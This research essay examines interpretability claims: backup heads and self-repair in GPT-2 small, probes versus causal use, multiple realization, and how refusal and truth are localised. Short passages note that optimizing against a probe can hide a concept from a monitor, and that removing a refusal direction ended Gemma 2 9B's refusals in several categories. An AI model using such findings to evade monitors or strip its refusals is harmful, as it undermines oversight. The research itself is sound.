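Ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit can understate how much they contribute. Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. After the removal, the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads identified in the 2023 study rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

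Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find such backups. A head that does nothing until the name movers are gone has the same effect in the intact network as a head that never does anything, namely none. Gong and colleagues prove that two such heads can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact network, so that no score based on these can distinguish them. They therefore compare the effect of removing a head u under two conditions:

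growth(u) = effect of removing u after the name movers are gone − effect of removing u while they are present.

The effect of removing a head is the average squared change in the output logits, with more weight on words to which the intact model assigns high probability. A head scores zero if removing it has no effect in either condition or the same effect in both.

| Score used to rank the heads | AUROC for the eight backup heads |
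|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Of the 133 other heads in the ranking, an average of about 53 rank above a given backup head with ordinary ablation, and about 8 do with the growth score. As a check, the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the model. The average AUROC of the growth scores for identifying the backups was then only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

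Gong and colleagues also tested whether the top eight heads carry out the repair. They removed the name movers but held the outputs of these eight at their values from the intact network, so that they could not respond. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads. The method apparently finds some heads that contribute to the repair but were not on the 2023 list.

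Adding the same eight heads to the circuit made it respond more like the full network when the researchers removed the name movers. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 when they added the documented backups. A circuit can therefore match the intact network well and still behave differently from it after an ablation.

The evidence from other cases is weaker. In 12 further tests on four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared growth scores with the results of freezing heads. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by growth completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did, but they did better than the next most obvious candidates in only five of the eight. A researcher must also specify which heads to remove first, so the method can find the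 backups for a known mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

### Opposition that weakens

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from connections that are active all along. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues paired each statement with a partner that had the opposite truth value but almost the same wording, and then set the main neuron's activation to

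a(λ) = m − λΔ/2.

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. The "dose" λ is 1 when the neuron is unchanged, 0 when it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading, and −1 when it has the partner's activation. At each dose, the researchers measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict, and found that this contribution E roughly follows a straight line:

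E(λ) = own + γλ.

For one late neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the contribution on true statements follows the line −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ scales the main neuron's signal. The contribution is −1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.33 when the signal is removed (λ = 0), and +0.40 when it is reversed (λ = −1). Removing the signal raises the contribution by 0.73, which researchers running an ablation study would record as repair. But the contribution still counts against the correct answer, only less strongly.

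This view also explains why different ablation methods give different amounts of repair. A method may set the main neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random prompt, but the data determine the resulting dose, which varies from prompt to prompt. Some doses are far outside the range of natural activations, where the relationship is no longer linear.

Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. The other 16 passed the signal on and weakened with it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses, and these lines predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). A quadratic curve predicted them better. The experiment therefore supports a smooth response rather than a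 backup that switches on at some threshold, but it does not show that the response is exactly linear.

They found the same pattern in the indirect-object circuit. Of the ten later heads that the name movers could affect, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Five of those seven were backup heads. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier work had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. When the name movers promote "Mary" less strongly, this head has less to suppress.

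A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. This would also be true of a backup that takes over gradually, so the slope alone doesn't show that a head opposes the correct answer. The eight backup heads studied by Gong and colleagues had a combined direct effect of +0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they already supported the correct name. Weakening opposition therefore describes the suppressing head well but fits the backups poorly. Ahmad and colleagues add that the backups respond in proportion to how much of the name movers' signal is lost.

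Freezing a head doesn't show whether it is a backup that adds support after the ablation or an opponent that reduces its opposition. Freezing prevents either change, so the logit difference falls in both cases. The growth score is better at telling them apart, because a real backup has a larger effect after the ablation. In the Gemma example, removing the signal shrinks the late neuron's effect from 1.06 to 0.33, so its growth would be negative and the method would not select it.

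In counting realizations, a backup head that supplies "Mary" when the name movers are gone counts as a second one, but a neuron that merely opposes the answer less does not. The network uses the backup head mainly under unusual conditions. When a behaviour survives the ablation of a component, an experimenter therefore needs to measure how much the remaining components supported or opposed the answer beforehand in order to conclude that the network encodes the same thing twice.

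## What can be said about where a concept is located

Researchers often describe a concept's location in a sentence such as "the model represents refusal at layer 20". This could mean any of four claims, and the difference matters if the model still refuses after an ablation at layer 20. Each claim in the table adds something to the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Decodability: a probe can read the concept at the site | Success on new examples, well above what the same probe achieves on an untrained network or with shuffled labels |
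| Use: the network relies on the concept there to produce its output | Changing the activation along the concept's direction changes the output as expected, and equally large changes in other directions do not |
| Generality: it does so in every case of a stated class | The same intervention works on cases from the whole class, checked one by one or by subgroup |
| Uniqueness: the network encodes the concept nowhere else | After removal at the site, no probe can read the concept elsewhere and no behaviour still depends on it |

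Generality is difficult to test because an average can hide failures. If an intervention works fully in 90 per cent of cases and not at all in the rest, its average effect still looks strong. Testing cases one by one helps reveal such failures. If 300 cases chosen at random from a population all succeed, the failure rate in that population is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce such a run only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This result does not extend to kinds of case outside that population.

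The claim that a concept is encoded at only one site needs careful wording, because the residual stream passes on what each layer writes. A concept that a probe can read at layer 20 is usually readable at layer 21 too, but the copy at layer 21 depends on the one at layer 20. The claim is useful if it means that no encoding of the concept would remain after someone removed it at the named site.

Few applications need all four claims. A monitor needs the concept to be decodable in every case it will encounter, whether or not the network uses the encoding the monitor reads or has others. Someone who wants to remove an ability from a model needs the encoding to be unique, because one remaining encoding may be enough to preserve the ability.

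### The missing premise

A common argument leads from a successful probe to a location in three steps:

1. At layer 33, a linear probe separates new true statements from new false ones.
2. Therefore the network represents truth at layer 33, along the probe's direction.
3. Therefore a false statement will get a low score there, whatever it is about.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones at layer 33 shows that the network represents truth there only if the probe has not picked up something that merely accompanies truth. Concluding that the probe will detect every statement the network represents as false requires the further, usually unstated, assumption that the network always represents falsehood along the probe's direction at that layer. Testing the probe on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data can't show that the network has no other representation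 of truth.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this as a gap between existence and uniqueness. They sort evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together. Interventional evidence shows what happens, usually on average, when an experimenter changes one of them. Counterfactual evidence concerns what would have happened in a single case if something had been different.

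The main example is refusal. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse more often, that establishes an effect only under the tested conditions. The model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the intervention may not work on new jailbreaks. A counterfactual result would identify the change that would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request, but applying it to other requests would require further assumptions.

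Counterfactuals are easier to test in a network than in a person, because an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. But the result depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, removing the name mover heads lowers the logit difference much less when later heads can respond than when the experimenter freezes eight of them. Both measurements are correct, but only the smaller drop describes what the network does after the removal.

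Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. In roughly half, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the evidence supports. They attribute this mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. The proportion depends on how one reads common verbs. Joshi and colleagues hold that "encodes" can imply a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeded.

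### Decoding without use

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* tested whether the features behind a probe's score also determine the model's next token. The researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of two small models with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct a layer's output from its input. This let them trace which features contributed to the probe's score on a prompt and which contributed to the next token's logit. They then removed features that appeared in only one trace, or in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

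| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The probe's toxicity score fell by 60 per cent while every next token stayed the same, so a high probe score is not evidence that the model is using the concept to choose its next token. The separation between probe score and token choice was weaker for truthfulness.

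The paper concludes that the model encodes a concept and generates output through separate mechanisms, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The features in the second row were already known from the tracing to contribute little to the next token, so their small effect on it partly reflects how the researchers selected them. The features behind both quantities accounted for as much of the toxicity score as the features behind the probe's score alone, and removing them changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases. The model might use its representation of toxicity through those shared features. It might also use it later in the reply, which a test of one token cannot detect. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed neither the score nor the output, which provides no evidence of a separation.

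### Editing a fact at another layer

Even an intervention that works may not reveal where a network stores something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed this for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. At the time, a leading way to locate a fact was causal tracing:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
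2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token.
4. Compute the share of the lost probability that returns. If it rises to 0.47, the share is (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.51.

ROME, an editing method, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers chose the layer partly because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, had pointed to that part of the network. If edits worked by overwriting a fact where the network stores it, they should succeed most often on facts that tracing locates at the edited layer.

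Hase and colleagues tested how well tracing results predict edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Average edit success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that high success is also evidence against the assumption, because edits worked at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

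The residual stream may explain why an edit can work at a layer that doesn't hold the original record of a fact. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes another layer add 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although its original record of the fact is intact. A successful edit or steering vector therefore shows that an experimenter can control the answer from that site. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to match causal tracing more closely. Tracing results predicted success on that task to some extent, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than using them to choose the layer.

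### Thousands of explanations for one small network

It is hard to show that an explanation of a network is the only correct one, even when a researcher can search the entire network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, then counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests perfectly.

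Researchers first tried every possible subset of a network's neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can fit two labels. Suppose it computes a + b, where each input is 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if values of 1 or more count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Its activations are the same in both cases, and the rest of the circuit may be consistent with either label.

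Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

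The network has one set of weights and carries out one computation on each input, so these counts do not mean that it computes XOR in 45,543 ways. Many of the circuits presumably differ by only a connection or two. The experiment shows that the standard tests cannot single out one description of the network's computation, a problem called non-identifiability. In multiple realization, by contrast, the network itself handles different cases in different ways. Researchers can confuse the two, because teams that find different circuits for refusal may have found two mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one.

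The networks were also very small, and two binary inputs have only four combinations, so they rule out few explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

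### Pain and jade

Philosophers have debated the consequences of multiple realization since 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one physical-chemical state, that state would have to occur in every creature that feels pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and never in a creature that cannot feel it. Putnam thought the theory almost certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in two premises: some mental kinds can be realized by several distinct physical kinds, and a mental kind that can be realized in several ways is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any specific physical kind.

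Fodor (1974) extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. Reducing psychology to physics would require replacing "pain" in every psychological law with a physical description. Given multiple realization, this description would be a long list, such as "this state in humans, or that state in octopuses, or …". Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any law of physics, so psychology would keep its own laws about pain.

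Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion. Jade turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, but we check the records and find that every one was jadeite. The samples then give us no reason to expect that nephrite is green, so "jade is green" is really two claims, and only one has support. By contrast, African and non-African emeralds have the same structure, so evidence about one group supports predictions about the other.

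Kim argued that pain is like jade if its physical realizations are as different as Putnam and Fodor believed. Confirming a law about pain in humans would then give psychologists no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. There would be separate theories of human and Martian pain, but no single science of pain.

Some philosophers doubt that the realizations would be so different. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that a function restricts which physical systems can perform it, so Putnam's bet was less safe than it seemed. Kim, by contrast, allowed that one system might have alternative mechanisms for the same state, and Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that realizations might vary within one person at a single moment. Horgan's suggestion can be tested in language models, because researchers can record every activation.

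### Truth and refusal as kinds

Kim's argument depends on whether evidence from some members of a kind supports predictions about others, which a transfer test measures. Factual, logical and fictional truth in Llama-3.3-70B resemble African and non-African emeralds, because probes trained on one type also work on the others. Factual falsehood and sycophantic lying look more like jadeite and nephrite. A probe may give low scores to thousands of factual falsehoods, but those results hardly help to predict its scores for sycophantic lies.

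Kim's argument also applies to probes trained jointly on several kinds of falsehood. If such a probe's direction is a sum of separate encodings, its success on each kind is a separate finding. But poor transfer alone does not show that the network encodes truth in different ways, because the probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth.

In Gemma 2 9B, the 11 categories of refusal behave like one kind when researchers add a direction, but like several kinds when they remove a direction. Whether to treat refusal as one kind therefore depends on which of these effects researchers want to predict.

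The answer also depends on how we define refusal. Miłkowski argues in *Computation and Multiple Realizability* that whether a computation has several realizations depends on how we describe its function. If refusal means declining a request, all 11 categories are cases of it. If it means declining a request because it is harmful, a reply such as "I can't open attachments" is not a refusal, and its separate direction is not a second realization of the concept.

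### A challenge to causal explanation

If a network can produce the same behaviour in several ways, a causal account of one of them may be of limited use. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that causal research on AI safety depends on two assumptions: that the structures inside AI systems will remain stable enough for current methods to keep working as the systems become more capable, and that these structures are a reliable basis for claims about safety.

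Claims about where a concept is located are harder to support if the network can represent that concept in more than one way (multiple realization). After a component is ablated, another pathway can take over part of its work, which is called self-repair. Fine-tuning can move a direction that a monitor depends on, and optimizing against a probe can move a concept into a form that the probe does not detect.

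This objection is strong against claims of uniqueness and claims of generality beyond the tested cases, but much weaker against causal claims that state their conditions. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify what they are measuring, which interventions they allow and which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open. They also point out that the amount of ambiguity that is acceptable can depend on the task. To classify inputs, it is enough to know the activations up to an affine map. Steering may require only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires its individual coordinates. Uncertainty about the exact mechanism can therefore rule out a precise edit without affecting a monitor.

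### Recognising the same procedure in different models

Networks with different internals may still carry out the same procedure, and an explanation at that level would survive the differences. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They test this for a pair of models without having to describe the procedure:

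1. Find the components of each model that do not matter for the task, and alter them to make variants that should still follow the same procedure.
2. Measure how well linear maps convert the activations of one model into those of another.
3. Check how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If both models follow the same procedure, a model should be closer to its own variant about half the time. If they follow different procedures, it should nearly always be closer to its own variant. Let r be the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. The score, called congruity, is then

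congruity = 1 − |2r − 1|.

An r of 0.5 gives a congruity of 1, and an r of 0.95 gives 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Models that used the same procedure had high congruity. Models that used four different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with models that used two counting procedures. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher, for reasons that remain unclear.

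These results support the view that activations can vary and still have a common explanation. But the method does not solve the problem of location, because a researcher must first know which components are irrelevant, and a backup head can look irrelevant until another component fails. Sun and Toneva compared whole tasks rather than encodings of a concept such as truth. However, one of their experiments compared two tasks within GPT-2, so a similar test could in principle compare how a model processes factual falsehoods and sycophantic lies.

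### The uniformity standard

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation of truth a belief. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right, and coherent across rewordings and logical combinations of statements. The model should use it to produce its output. It should also be uniform, meaning the same decoding method works across subjects.

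The standard most relevant to multiple realization is uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses when the subject changes as a different method of decoding, even though it lies along the same line. A model with a separate direction for every subject might still track truth piecemeal, but it would have no single representation that works like a belief. They expect real models to fall between this case and perfect uniformity, and they treat the different directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against strong uniformity.

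They also make the uniformity standard depend on the available methods. Probes for complex statements sometimes work best at later layers than probes for simple ones. If a theory predicted the right layer for each statement, a method that used those predictions could still be uniform. In the Othello network, for example, a rule that reverses the black-disc probe's sign on White's turn works throughout the game.

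A rule for adjusting a probe to new cases must identify the right direction before anyone has labelled those cases. A list of corrections compiled after each failure would fit all past cases but give no guidance on the next one. Some rules that meet this requirement exist for truth in language models, such as combining the directions for affirmative and negated statements. Researchers do not yet have a comparable rule for adjusting a factual truth probe to detect sycophantic lies.

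Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows. Meeting this standard would therefore support a claim of generality, but the network could still have other encodings that the method does not depend on.

### One claim rewritten

Take the claim "Gemma 2 9B stores refusal along a single direction". Joad and colleagues removed a direction and observed the model's replies, so their evidence supports a claim about the effect of an intervention, which "stores" does not describe. Many refusals remained, so they did not establish that the direction is the only one. They reported results by category, which makes it possible to say which requests the claim covers. The outcome also depended heavily on how they estimated the direction, so the claim should be about the one they removed:

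Removing one safety direction from Gemma 2 9B ended all refusals of the tested requests about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. However, the model still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the tested requests in each of four categories about its own limits or missing information.
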